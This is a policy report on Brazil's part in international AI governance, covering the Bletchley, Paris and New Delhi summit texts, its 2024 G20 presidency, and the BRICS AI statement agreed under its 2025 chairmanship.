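# Brazil in international AI governance: Bletchley, the G20 and BRICS

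## Who speaks for Brazil on AI abroad, and what did it sign at Bletchley?

Brazil endorsed several international texts on artificial intelligence between 2023 and 2025. The first was the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on at a summit in England on 1 November 2023. Two more came from groups that Brazil was chairing, the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025, where its government put AI on the agenda as a question of inequality between countries. Brazil also signed the statement of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. All four texts are political declarations of what governments believe and intend to do. They are not treaties, and no court can enforce them.

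The venues differ in membership and structure. The G20 brings together nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. BRICS, a group of emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, had eleven members in 2025. The United Nations has two new processes on AI, the International Independent Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which both grew out of its 2024 Global Digital Compact. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have the least structure. In *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, written for the Brazilian digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta (2025) likened them to a "diplomatic fair" where the host organises the event much as it likes while governments bargain over who will hold the next one.

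In the G20 and BRICS, the chair passes to another member each year. The chair picks the priorities, convenes the working groups, circulates drafts and looks for wording that every member can accept. It cannot bind the other members, and a determined objector can keep a sentence out. The chair can publish a statement in its own name if it wants to put more on record than the members have agreed. The UK government did so after Bletchley in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which commits nobody else.

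"Global South" means the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, as a political grouping rather than a geographic region. In July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI asking that global governance meet the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South". Countries in the group have very unequal AI capacity, since China has large AI developers of its own and most of the others import the technology. The group has no appointed spokesman. Before the New Delhi summit, as Zanatta observed, India was presenting itself as the voice of developing countries, a role Brazil had also been playing.

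### Who does what in Brasília

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, usually known as Itamaraty, negotiates for Brazil. The government's outline of the ministry lists one secretariat for multilateral political affairs and another that covers areas from trade promotion to science, technology and innovation, so Itamaraty has its own staff for the subject. The foreign minister spoke at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and a diplomat spoke for Brazil when the UN launched the Global Dialogue that September.

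The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) supplies the AI policy, mainly through the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), the federal programme of public investment in AI. Valadares, the MCTI director responsible for digital science and technology, described how the plan is run in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides from August 2025. A working group of fifteen bodies manages the plan under the government's interministerial committee for digital transformation, and MCTI coordinates it. The members include Itamaraty (the foreign ministry), the president's chief-of-staff office, the ministries of finance, industry, education and justice, the national development bank and several research funders. The group monitors the plan, proposes changes and reports once a year to the committee and to the national science council. MCTI's mandate to coordinate this domestic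 programme doesn't give it a say over what Brazil's diplomats agree to abroad, though it does work with Itamaraty in the group.

Other offices handle other areas of digital policy. The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services coordinates the plan's work on AI in government. The Ministry of Communications is responsible for telecommunications and connectivity. The Presidency's communications secretariat works on information integrity, meaning people's access to reliable, diverse and accurate information. All three sit on MCTI's working group. An international text on AI can easily cover all these subjects, in which case a diplomat needs positions from several ministries before negotiating.

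MCTI also conducts some technical diplomacy. In August 2024 its minister, Luciana Santos, received Serbia's ambassador, who brought an invitation to a Global Partnership on AI meeting in Belgrade that December. The partnership is an intergovernmental forum for expert cooperation. Brazil had been a member since 2020 and planned to take a larger part in 2025, according to O Mundo Diplomático's *Ministra da Tecnologia se encontra com embaixador da Sérvia* (2024). The ministry held a seminar during the G20 year and a meeting of science ministers during the BRICS year.

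It lacked a permanent group of specialists for this work. The PBIA provides for a network of experts to support Brazil in international debates on AI, but Valadares's slides still listed that network among the actions awaiting approval of a science fund's annual investment plan. By then the G20 presidency was over and the BRICS leaders had already adopted their AI statement.

### The Bletchley Declaration

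The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It begins with the AI systems already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and lists concerns about human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The signatories called all of these "critically important" before turning to what they called "frontier AI".

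The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. The definition contains no measure of computing power or test score, and it doesn't specify whether "today" means November 2023 or the time of reading. If it means November 2023, the class grows every year as ordinary models overtake the best ones of that date, whereas if it means the time of reading, the class stays small and always consists of the newest systems. A regulator would have to choose between these meanings, though a declaration can leave the question open.

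The signatories traced the risk to deliberate misuse and to loss of control over systems whose aims do not match human intent. They said part of the difficulty is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. In the declaration's best-known sentence, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Brazil accepted that wording, as did China and the United States.

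The signatories agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and to keep their scientific understanding of those risks current as capabilities grow. They also agreed that each country would develop its own risk-based policies, including evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and public-sector expertise, alongside greater transparency from companies. To support this work, they resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" that would complement existing collaborations. They said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility", to be met through testing and evaluation, and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

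The passage on development matters most for a country in Brazil's position, and it is the weakest in the text. The signatories "welcome" approaches and policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and help to close the development gap. This wording does not commit them to act themselves, whereas they resolved to act on the research network. They named no donor, sum or programme, so a government that wanted help with computers or training got little more than a sentence it could quote later.

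The declaration leaves nearly everything else to each state. Countries "should consider" a proportionate approach that favours innovation, may classify risks "where appropriate", and may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". No signatory committed to pass a law, license a model, create an institute or report on progress. This made joining easy, and New Zealand, which was on the list of attendees, added its name almost a year later, in October 2024. Brazil could endorse the declaration without changing any domestic rules, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how seriously its government took frontier risk.

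No record has turned up of who represented Brazil at the summit itself or what that person said. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes Brazil among the governments but names no individuals. It lists no Brazilian university, company or civil-society group, although it includes organisations from other countries, such as Alibaba and the National University of Cordoba. The government's press release that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists Brazil among the endorsing countries, but the only foreign officials it quotes are French and South Korean.

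A month later the group that oversaw Brazil's national AI strategy, the forerunner of the plan, met online. According to the minutes, MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), the acting secretary for digital transformation, Henrique Miguel, spoke of growing international demand for Brazil's position on its AI strategies and possible future policies. An official from Itamaraty attended. The minutes contain no reference to the Bletchley Declaration, but the omission may mean little, since they are a short summary of a meeting about revising a domestic strategy, with presentations on indicators, research funding, AI in the public sector and the regulation debate. Miguel did not say where the demand came from. Either the recent summit or Brazil's G20 presidency, which had begun four days earlier, could explain it.

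### Brazil at the later summits

Brazil signed none of the texts from the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its absence from the leaders' document on safety science, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), means little, because only ten countries and the European Union signed it. Its absence from the ministers' statement is more significant. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories to that statement. Of the countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are not on the list, and Ireland is a member of the EU, which did sign.

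Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed, and so did Mexico, which had not been part of Bletchley. The list therefore does not support reading Brazil's absence as a Global South protest against an agenda of extreme risks. Brazil may have objected to the text, or it may have been short of people in the middle of its G20 year. Without an explanation from Brasília, there is no good way to tell which.

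Brazil played a modest part in the scientific work that began at Bletchley. In May 2024 Agência FAPESP, the news service of São Paulo's research foundation, reported in *World experts create document on AI capabilities and risks* (2024) that André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho had joined the international advisory committee for a British-backed report on AI capabilities and risks. It later became the International AI Safety Report. Carvalho directs the mathematics and computing institute of the University of São Paulo in São Carlos and coordinates an AI research centre that MCTI helps to fund. The agency reported that he was invited but not who had proposed him, so it is unconfirmed whether the Brazilian government formally nominated him.

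Brazil returned as a signatory at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the list of countries that the Prime Minister of Canada published with the summit's statement. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes the organisers as moving from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The signatories still commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for helping to advance cooperation on safety, although Brazil had not signed the Seoul ministerial statement. They also promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity.

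The New Delhi summit of February 2026 suited Brazil's themes even better, because the Indian government built it around development, work, inclusion and public services. Zanatta stressed that it was the first of the series in the Global South. ThePrint's report of the official release lists Brazil among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Three more had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The text was undemanding enough for both Washington and Beijing to endorse, and Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described it as nonbinding and the week as thin on firm commitments. Later in 2026, France, which chaired the G7, included Brazil among several partner countries in the group's AI discussions, according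 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

In November 2026 a much smaller group returned to frontier safety. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. Whether Brazil was one of the six is unconfirmed, and no Brazilian announcement of a signature has turned up.

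Brazil is confirmed to have endorsed the summit texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, adoption or development had replaced extreme risk as the main subject. Brazil's endorsements could mean that its government cares more about access to AI than about the technology's most dangerous forms, or that it signs whatever broad text most countries are signing.

### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

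After Bletchley, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024 they launched an international network. Brazil has had no such institute and does not belong to the network, though Kenya does. In 2025 CEBRI, a foreign-policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, published a report with a design for an institute called the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio) wrote the report with CEBRI's support, and Microsoft, one of CEBRI's corporate associates, paid for part of it.

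ITS Rio's argument starts from complaints that the first institutes focused too much on a narrow set of dangers, sometimes existential ones, neglected issues such as bias and competitiveness, and overlapped with existing technical standards bodies. The Brazilian institute it proposes would give equal weight to the risks and uses of AI. Experts would lead it, and government, companies and researchers would share its governance so that none of them could capture it. It would do research, write technical guidance and connect Brazilian laboratories with institutes abroad, reusing their test methods where possible. It would advise but have no power to regulate, which would be the job of the national AI authority in a bill that the Senate had passed in December 2024 and the Chamber of Deputies was then considering.

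The double mandate is debatable. An institute that must also promote the technology has a reason to judge it leniently, and the companies with most to gain from the "opportunities" half would help run it. But a body devoted only to frontier risk might struggle to find money or political support in a country whose government talks mostly about development. ITS Rio tested the draft in March 2025 with more than 25 Brazilian participants, two thirds of them from government organisations. Some wanted the institute to work only on safety and "red lines", uses of AI that no one should permit. Others suggested building on Inmetro, the national metrology institute, which already had an AI centre, and several wanted Brazil to produce technology as well as buy it.

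They also pointed out that the PBIA provides for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, which could duplicate some of the same work. In August 2025 Valadares still listed that centre among the plan's intentions. The governance work MCTI had reported as delivered by then was a guide to generative AI for public servants and an observatory that collects data on AI in Brazil, neither of which tests models. What the government has since done about the centre or CEBRI's proposal is unconfirmed.

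## What did Brazil's G20 presidency get agreed on AI in 2024?

In September 2024, under Brazil's chairmanship, the G20's digital ministers agreed that unequal access to AI between countries is a problem and that governments should cooperate to reduce it. They promised no money or computers for this. Two months later, the G20 leaders repeated the concern but left out most of the detail.

### The working group and Brazil's priority

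Officials in the Digital Economy Working Group negotiated the ministers' declaration. For 2024 Brazil gave the group four priorities: connectivity, digital government, information integrity and AI. Luciano Mazza, an ambassador from Brazil's foreign ministry, coordinated the work. Serpro, the federal government's IT company, hosted the first meeting, and according to its article *Grupo de economia digital do G20 apresenta os primeiros resultados*, five ministries took part because the subject was so complex.

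At the group's last meeting, described in G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of…* (2024), the Ministry of Communications presented the results on connectivity, the Ministry of Management those on digital government, and the Presidency's communications secretariat those on disinformation. Renata Mielli, a special adviser at MCTI, covered AI. As "knowledge partners", the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) helped with connectivity indicators, the OECD with digital identity, and UNESCO with AI and information integrity.

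The AI priority was called "Artificial Intelligence for Inclusive Sustainable Development and Inequalities Reduction". The presidency explained its choice in *Digital Economy*, on the G20 Brasil website, arguing that international debate had centred on generative models and ethical use and had not gone deep enough into "the concentration of capacities, datasets, and infrastructure in a few actors". As a result, it said, AI failed to reflect the world's range of languages, cultures and places. Mielli put it more bluntly at the first meeting, where Serpro reported her saying that a few companies, not even a few countries, controlled the production chain. She was criticising corporate power as well as inequality between rich and poor states, but the point about corporate power was dropped during the negotiations.

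### MCTI's seminar in Brasília

On 17 April 2024, the day before the group's second meeting was due to begin, MCTI held a public seminar on AI and inequality. It had support from UNESCO, Itamaraty, the data protection authority, Brazil's internet steering committee, and the G20's business, think-tank and civil-society groups. The chair's summary, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development* (G20 Digital Economy Working Group), groups the discussion under six themes: infrastructure and access, digital sovereignty, ethics and social impact, skilled people, governance and regulation, and international cooperation.

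The speakers on infrastructure worried that developing countries would export data to richer ones and depend on large technology companies for everything else. According to the summary, developed countries have 80% of the world's data centres, and the gap in high-performance computing is even wider. One proposal was to extend the sharing of computing resources between industry and universities to the Global South, so that researchers there could work with foreign partners without emigrating. Another concern was that speech-recognition systems work poorly for indigenous languages, of which Brazil has about 274.

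The session on digital sovereignty (a state's ability to set its own digital rules and have its own infrastructure, data and skills) produced four tasks for developing countries: training specialists, writing data policies, investing in computing and regulating platforms. The seminar's conclusions put investment in AI infrastructure in developing countries first. They also recommended teaching AI at every level of education, making data centres more efficient, and developing international standards. Participants wanted different countries' rules to work together in an "emancipatory and not colonizing" way. In her speech, MCTI's minister, Luciana Santos, linked the event to domestic policy, saying the government had begun revising its AI strategy to develop a production chain.

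No other government had to approve this summary, so it is a better guide than the later declaration to what MCTI and its guests wanted.

### What the ministers agreed at Maceió

The digital ministers of the G20 (2024) adopted their declaration in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September. Under information integrity, they noted AI's effect on the speed and reach of disinformation. In paragraph 15, they said they wanted systems that personalise, moderate or generate content to be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable", with human oversight. They also said that technical methods of tracing where content came from "may help" people to recognise AI-generated material.

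Paragraphs 17 to 23 are the dedicated AI section. The first three contain mostly familiar material. In them, the ministers reaffirmed the G20's own AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, acknowledged two UN resolutions, and committed themselves to policies that are risk-based, "development-oriented" and "innovation-friendly". Brazil's gains are in paragraphs 20 and 21.

In paragraph 20 the ministers acknowledged that "the AI and other digital divides" create challenges, and that disparities between developed and developing countries should shrink. They also said AI systems "should seek to reflect" diverse languages, cultures, races and places, using varied and representative datasets, which was close to the presidency's original complaint.

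In paragraph 21, the ministers noted "with concern" that AI could widen the divides, and called for cooperation on capacity building and joint research. They also stressed the importance of enabling developing countries to build expertise, "harnessing data and compute resources" and using open-source technology and open data. The ministers thus agreed in a G20 text that developing countries need computing power, but the sentence is about those countries' ability to use it, and no minister committed to supplying any.

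Technology transfer got the most guarded wording. The ministers supported "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing, on mutually agreed terms". This leaves the owner of a technology free to decide whether to share it and at what price, as it would be without a declaration. The summary of MCTI's own seminar also describes transfer as "voluntary", so Brazil may not have sought much stronger wording.

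The last two paragraphs of the section note members' use of AI in public services and the April seminar.

The AI section contains nothing on frontier models or catastrophic risk, so the largest AI negotiation Brazil led that year added nothing to the safety agenda. The ministers referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to mitigating risks, but the risks they described were bias, discrimination and wider divides. Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks ten months earlier but did not bring that subject into the G20 text, although the seminar had touched on general-purpose AI and terrorist use of the technology. The omission fits Brazil's stated view that other debates had neglected inequality, and a chair with limited negotiating time had reason to use it on what nobody else was raising.

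### The toolkit, the public-services report and Annex 4

MCTI coordinated two reports with UNESCO for the G20 Digital Economy Working Group. *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024) came out in August and covered G20 members' use of AI in government. *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) followed in September. Its contributors included Mielli and Henrique Miguel, also of MCTI.

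The toolkit is a method for assessing how well prepared a country is to develop and use AI. A government answers a questionnaire adapted from UNESCO's, and analysts combine the answers with statistics from bodies such as the ITU, the OECD and the World Bank. The assessment covers six areas: national strategy, infrastructure, research and education, law, social and cultural conditions, and the workforce. The Brazilian version collects more data than UNESCO's on who has the technology and trained people that AI development requires.

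The questionnaire was first used in 2024, when Brazil invited G20 members and guest countries to answer it. The published toolkit includes an analysis of the results. It is unconfirmed whether any government has since used the questionnaire or the public-services report to plan policy. At Maceió the ministers "welcomed" Annex 4, a short document on the resources countries need for AI, but recorded only that the Brazilian presidency had "presented" the toolkit.

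Annex 4 summarises much of the same material, but the wording changed between the presidency's report and the text for all members.

| Subject | Toolkit | Annex 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the resources | "concentrated markets", with "few big corporations and countries" leading | "not all countries have access to key enabling resources" |
| Infrastructure | Gaps in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity | Gaps in "the deployment of relevant AI resources for sustainable development" |
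| Research and patents | "An important concentration emerges" | "Innovation capacity related to AI differs across countries" |
| National control | "Digital and AI autonomy" | "Digital and AI empowerment" |

Brazil chose the priority because of concentration, but neither Annex 4 nor the declaration's AI section uses the word. Negotiation most likely explains the omission, since several G20 members are home to the companies concerned, though no public record shows who objected to what. Brazil did keep part of the idea of autonomy in a recommendation to improve countries' capacity "to determine their own digital and AI future". Annex 4 also recommends investment in infrastructure and training, with targeted support for low- and middle-income countries. It presents these as recommendations outlined by the Brazilian presidency, with no budget or deadline.

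### What outside groups asked for

The G20's "engagement groups" bring it recommendations from outside government. On 10 September 2024, four of them, representing civil society (C20), trade unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women's organisations (W20), published a joint text on AI. They had begun it at a think-tank event in São Luís in June. Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the groups combined their demands to give them more weight.

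The *São Luís Declaration* (C20, L20, T20 and W20, 2024) asked for much more than the ministers did. The groups wanted a UN scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and based in a Global South country. They wanted companies to be required to disclose human-rights impact assessments for high-risk AI, accept external audits and give qualified researchers access to data. They sought guarantees of collective bargaining and shorter hours without loss of pay. They also proposed using development aid to help poorer countries take part, and reforming intellectual property law, because trade secrets kept data enclosed and AI systems opaque. They cited the Bletchley Declaration and asked developers to report publicly what advanced models can and cannot do, which brought them closer to the frontier-safety debate than the ministers were.

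The ministers shared the groups' concern about representative data and gaps in capacity. Annex 3, on information integrity, also contains ideas similar to some of the groups' proposals on transparency. It lists support for researchers' access to platform and AI data as a possible approach for governments and suggests encouraging companies to publish human-rights checks, but nothing in the annex is mandatory. The ministers did not propose a scientific panel, aid commitments or collective bargaining. The groups wanted to reform intellectual property, whereas the ministers repeatedly promised to respect it. The ministers took note of the engagement groups' inputs "to future work", and the six groups they named, "among others", did not include the unions' L20.

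The joint text's late release would have limited its effect. The groups announced it during the officials' final three-day meeting, and G20 Brasil reported that the officials had reached consensus by the next evening. Earlier contact through the seminar and the São Luís event probably mattered more. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Transformação Digital Inclusiva* that the ministers' and leaders' declarations reflected the groups' approach "to some extent". This modest conclusion is credible because Bioni and Pigatto helped to lead the think-tank group's digital task force and had reason to claim more.

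### What the leaders kept

João Brant, the communications secretariat's head of digital policy, told the Associated Press after the Maceió meeting that he hoped the leaders would refer to the ministers' text, according to DT Next's *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*. When the leaders of the G20 (2024) met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November, they reused the ministers' wording on how digital platforms and AI had changed the spread of information. MCTI had less success with its subject.

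Three paragraphs of the Rio declaration deal with AI. The leaders acknowledged "growing digital divides within and between countries" and called for capacity building for developing countries. They wanted discussions on international governance to include the voices of developed and developing countries, and recognised a role for the United Nations "alongside other existing fora". But the AI section leaves out the most practical parts of paragraphs 20 and 21 of the Maceió declaration, which covered computing power, open source, diverse datasets and technology transfer. It doesn't mention frontier risk either. The leaders also promised a "pro-innovation" approach that would limit risks, but almost any national policy could fit that description.

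The leaders did add a passage on work, encouraging companies to engage in "social dialogue and other forms of consultation" when introducing digital technology and welcoming a plan by labour ministers to write guidelines on AI in the workplace. In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest article on the presidency's website, Blanchet (2024) credited unions and social movements with this passage. Blanchet also wrote that the leaders recognised a role for collective negotiation, a claim that goes beyond the wording of the AI section.

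Finally, the leaders looked forward to a high-level initiative or task force on AI under South Africa, which took over the presidency for 2025.

### South Africa, the United States and Britain

South Africa set up the task force and pursued the inequality agenda in more detail. The results, set out in the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), issued in Cape Town on 30 September, include a UNESCO facility to advise governments on technology policy and an "AI for Africa Initiative", a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The statement also promises to promote access to computing power in African countries and calls for datasets in local and indigenous languages. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that the task force had addressed priorities of the G20's developing members.

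However, this was a chair's statement, whereas Brazil had obtained an agreed declaration. Research ICT Africa, a think tank that advised the South African presidency, described a "collapsed compromise" in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025). It said that key member states, which it did not name, had not supported the agenda, and that South Africa had built on the work of Brazil and India. South Africa's text was more specific than the Maceió declaration and had less backing, which suggests that vague wording helped Brazil reach consensus. The leaders who met in South Africa that November still welcomed the task force's work and recalled the Rio commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

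The United States took the presidency for 2026 and changed direction. Before technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that American officials and executives were presenting their country's lighter regulation as a model. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, noted that Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, and that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home.

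The G20 innovation ministerial ended with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement included the "Carolina Principles" on emerging technology, which favour research, commercialisation and adoption. They advise governments to use existing sector rules where appropriate and to add regulation only for new issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all twenty members had agreed.

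Brazil attended the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina, where China's vice-minister of commerce met the head of its delegation, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). If Lutnick's account is right, Brazil accepted the principles, even though the Brazilian Senate's AI bill provides for a national authority. On the American reading, the two are compatible. Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026) reports that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators. What Brazil's delegation argued for is unconfirmed. Yicai reports that China's vice-minister raised the gap between countries and recommended open source as a way to bridge it.

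The G20 leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

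## What did BRICS say about AI under Brazil's 2025 chairmanship?

On 6 July 2025, at their summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of the eleven BRICS countries issued a statement devoted entirely to AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, freedom for each country to make its own rules, and fairer access to the technology. They covered more topics than the G20 ministers had at Maceió, including payment for copyrighted work and artificial general intelligence. Like the ministers, they promised no money.

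### How the text came about

Brazil made AI governance one of the six priorities of its 2025 chairmanship. The Fórum Parlamentar do BRICS's *Declaração Conjunta*, a text by parliamentarians from member countries, lists the others: global health, trade and finance, climate change, peace and security, and the group's own institutions. According to New India Samachar (2025), an Indian government magazine, AI governance had never been so prominent on the BRICS agenda.

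Some of the ideas predated Brazil's chairmanship. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026) tracked the terms "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness" through BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025 in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*. In 2020 the leaders used sovereignty mainly in its ordinary political sense, and by 2025 they had tied it to technological autonomy and digital security. So Brazil did not have to persuade the other members that sovereignty extended to technology, and its contribution was to get them to agree on a separate AI text.

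It is less clear which office negotiated the AI document for Brazil. CEBRI's *Relatório do Evento* (2025), an account of a post-summit discussion at the foreign ministry's palace in Brasília, records that Brazil led the work on the document but names no office. Itamaraty is the most likely candidate, since it negotiates for Brazil and BRICS has no permanent secretariat to draft for the chair. Whether MCTI wrote any of the text is unconfirmed.

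Outside the government track, about 200 people from research groups, think tanks and non-governmental organisations prepared first drafts for a civil society forum, according to BRICS Brasil, the presidency's website. They worked in seven groups, two of which covered AI. No public record shows what the diplomats took from their drafts.

### An industry forum and a science ministers' meeting

MCTI took part in two meetings on AI before the summit. The first was a forum in Brasília on 20 May, which it organised with the Brazilian ministries for industry, small business and public management. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was the foreign partner. The programme, BRICS Brasil's *Fórum de Alto Nível do BRICS sobre Inteligência Artificial 2025* (2025), lists Henrique Miguel as MCTI's speaker at the opening, alongside Esther Dweck, the management minister, and a Chinese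 vice-minister.

The co-organiser was the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Centre. Its two senior officials on the programme both held posts at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute. The centre planned to launch a report on AI cooperation in BRICS and a catalogue of AI products, and to announce a strategic partnership with the University of São Paulo. The partnership's results are unconfirmed.

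Every speaker on the programme came from a Brazilian or Chinese organisation or from the UN's industrial development agency. Huawei had two speakers and ZTE one, and the Brazilian companies included Petrobras. The sessions covered data for industry, research cooperation and the use of AI in factories and firms, and none was about safety or rights. In practice this was a Brazilian-Chinese industry event held under the BRICS name, so it is poor evidence of what the other nine members wanted.

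The programme's introduction calls for data governance that would "build trust" and give developing countries equitable, secure and agreed access to good data. The leaders' statement, issued seven weeks later, contains nearly the same sentence. Either a draft of the statement was already circulating in May or both texts were based on an earlier BRICS understanding on the data economy, which the leaders cite. Itamaraty's head of trade in services and the data economy was due to speak at the forum, so at least one foreign ministry unit was working on the subject.

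The second meeting, of the eleven countries' science ministers, took place in Brasília on 25 June. Luciana Santos, the MCTI minister, warned that new technologies could widen the gaps between countries. "We are fighting to prevent a concentration of technology in just a few countries," she said, according to Souto, in *BRICS Advocates for Global South Leadership in New Technologies and Innovation*. She also argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, misrepresent a nation's culture and history when developers do not adapt them to it. She proposed that Brazil build models in Portuguese and pointed to SoberanIA, an initiative led from the state of Piauí, which she said had 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

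The ministers signed a declaration on wider access to technology and shared infrastructure, and endorsed an innovation plan for 2025 to 2030. They also extended a ten-year-old cooperation agreement to Indonesia, the newest member. Under that agreement, BRICS has 14 working groups on science and, by Souto's count, had issued six joint calls for research projects. MCTI could therefore already use the agreement to get scientists in different countries to work together, whereas the leaders' AI statement provides no way to do this.

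### What the leaders agreed

The AI statement was the first of three separate documents planned for the summit, along with ones on climate finance and health. Cardoso (2025) reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that the statement's guidelines would shape the group's common position in international forums, particularly in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development.

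BRICS leaders began by complaining about the "proliferation of governance initiatives", which they thought could worsen inequalities between countries. They wanted to strengthen AI governance through the UN and avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs", although their own guidelines were a new initiative from a group of eleven. They accepted, however, that regional bodies and multistakeholder bodies (those in which companies, researchers and civil society sit with governments) have complementary roles.

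On digital sovereignty, the leaders supported the right of all countries to set their own rules, build research capacity and develop "technological autonomy". A few paragraphs later, they warned against "regulatory fragmentation". Eleven countries writing their own AI laws will fragment regulation unless somebody makes those laws compatible. The leaders mentioned interoperable standards as a way of applying the guidelines, but did not assign anyone to develop the standards.

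The passages on data and copyright go further than most of the text. The leaders wanted developing countries to have access to good data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. They also wanted protection against AI's unauthorised use of copyrighted work, to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms", and transparency about models' inputs and outputs. A writer or musician could quote this against an AI developer, whereas the G20 ministers had offered only general respect for intellectual property. But the leaders did not say who should pay, for which uses, or how rights holders would find out that a company had trained on their work.

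The leaders were vaguer about access to the technology. They supported cooperation on access to "critical components", which presumably means chips, and on removing barriers to finance. They encouraged open-source development and small, specialised open models that need fewer resources, but only "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government that prefers closed models can keep them. They looked to "domestic measures" and multilateral development banks to fill gaps in infrastructure, but gave no task to BRICS's own bank, the New Development Bank.

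Technical standards matter to a country that imports AI because they can determine which products it may sell abroad. The leaders wanted governments, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies to help set them. They also said standards must not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of markets. Brazilian delegates could take this concrete demand into a standards committee.

The leaders listed job losses, more intense work and threats to workers' dignity as risks of AI, and called it "imperative" to protect workers' rights. They did not mention unions or collective bargaining. They asked developers to limit AI's emissions, its use of energy, water and materials, and its electronic waste, but gave no figures. They also worried that students who rely too much on AI might lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

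The leaders were firmer about bias, calling for tools to find and reduce it and for "independent audit mechanisms". They named women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly among those whom biased systems harm most. They also repeated Santos's concern about cultures that are poorly represented in datasets, and asked for multilingual data and local talent. Audits would burden developers if a government required them, but the leaders did not say who would count as independent or what would happen to a system that failed.

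The BRICS leaders' paragraph on AI safety is mostly about misuse. They said developers should design systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation. They also said countries should address "both immediate and long-term risks", though according to their own policies and security considerations. Elsewhere, they wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight". They did not ask for safety tests before a model's release or for incident reporting.

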